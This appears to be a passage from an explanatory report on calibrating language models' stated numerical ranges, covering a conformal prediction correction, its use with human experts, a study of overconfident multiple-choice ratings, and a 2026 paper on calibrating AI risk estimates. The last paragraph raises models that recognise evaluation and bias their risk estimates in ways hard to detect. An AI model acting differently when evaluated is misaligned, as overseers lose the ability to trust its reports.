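The researchers also corrected the stated ranges with a method called conformal prediction. On 500 practice questions, they measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. For a 99% range, they took the fifth-largest of these distances and widened every new range by that amount at both ends. The corrected ranges contained the right answer about 99% of the time on new questions.

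An analyst could do the same with human experts. With ten calibration questions, the analyst would get a 90% range by widening the expert's range by the largest of the ten distances. The new range would contain the truth at least 90% of the time on average if the target question were like a random draw from the same pool as the calibration questions. That condition is hard to meet, and all the questions would need a common scale, such as a logarithmic one. The correction also doesn't adjust the quartiles.

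Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a related problem with multiple-choice questions. Models rated their confidence in each of four possible answers. The ratings should have added up to 100%, but the average totals ran from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model had. If the same is true of numerical ranges, a model might judge a range more soundly when it appears to come from someone else. People are also much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one.

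In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that calibrating language models' risk estimates against real outcomes was still a key unresolved challenge. They also warned of circularity when a model estimates the risks of AI, because it has the same kind of design as the systems being assessed. As models become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect without checking them against real outcomes.
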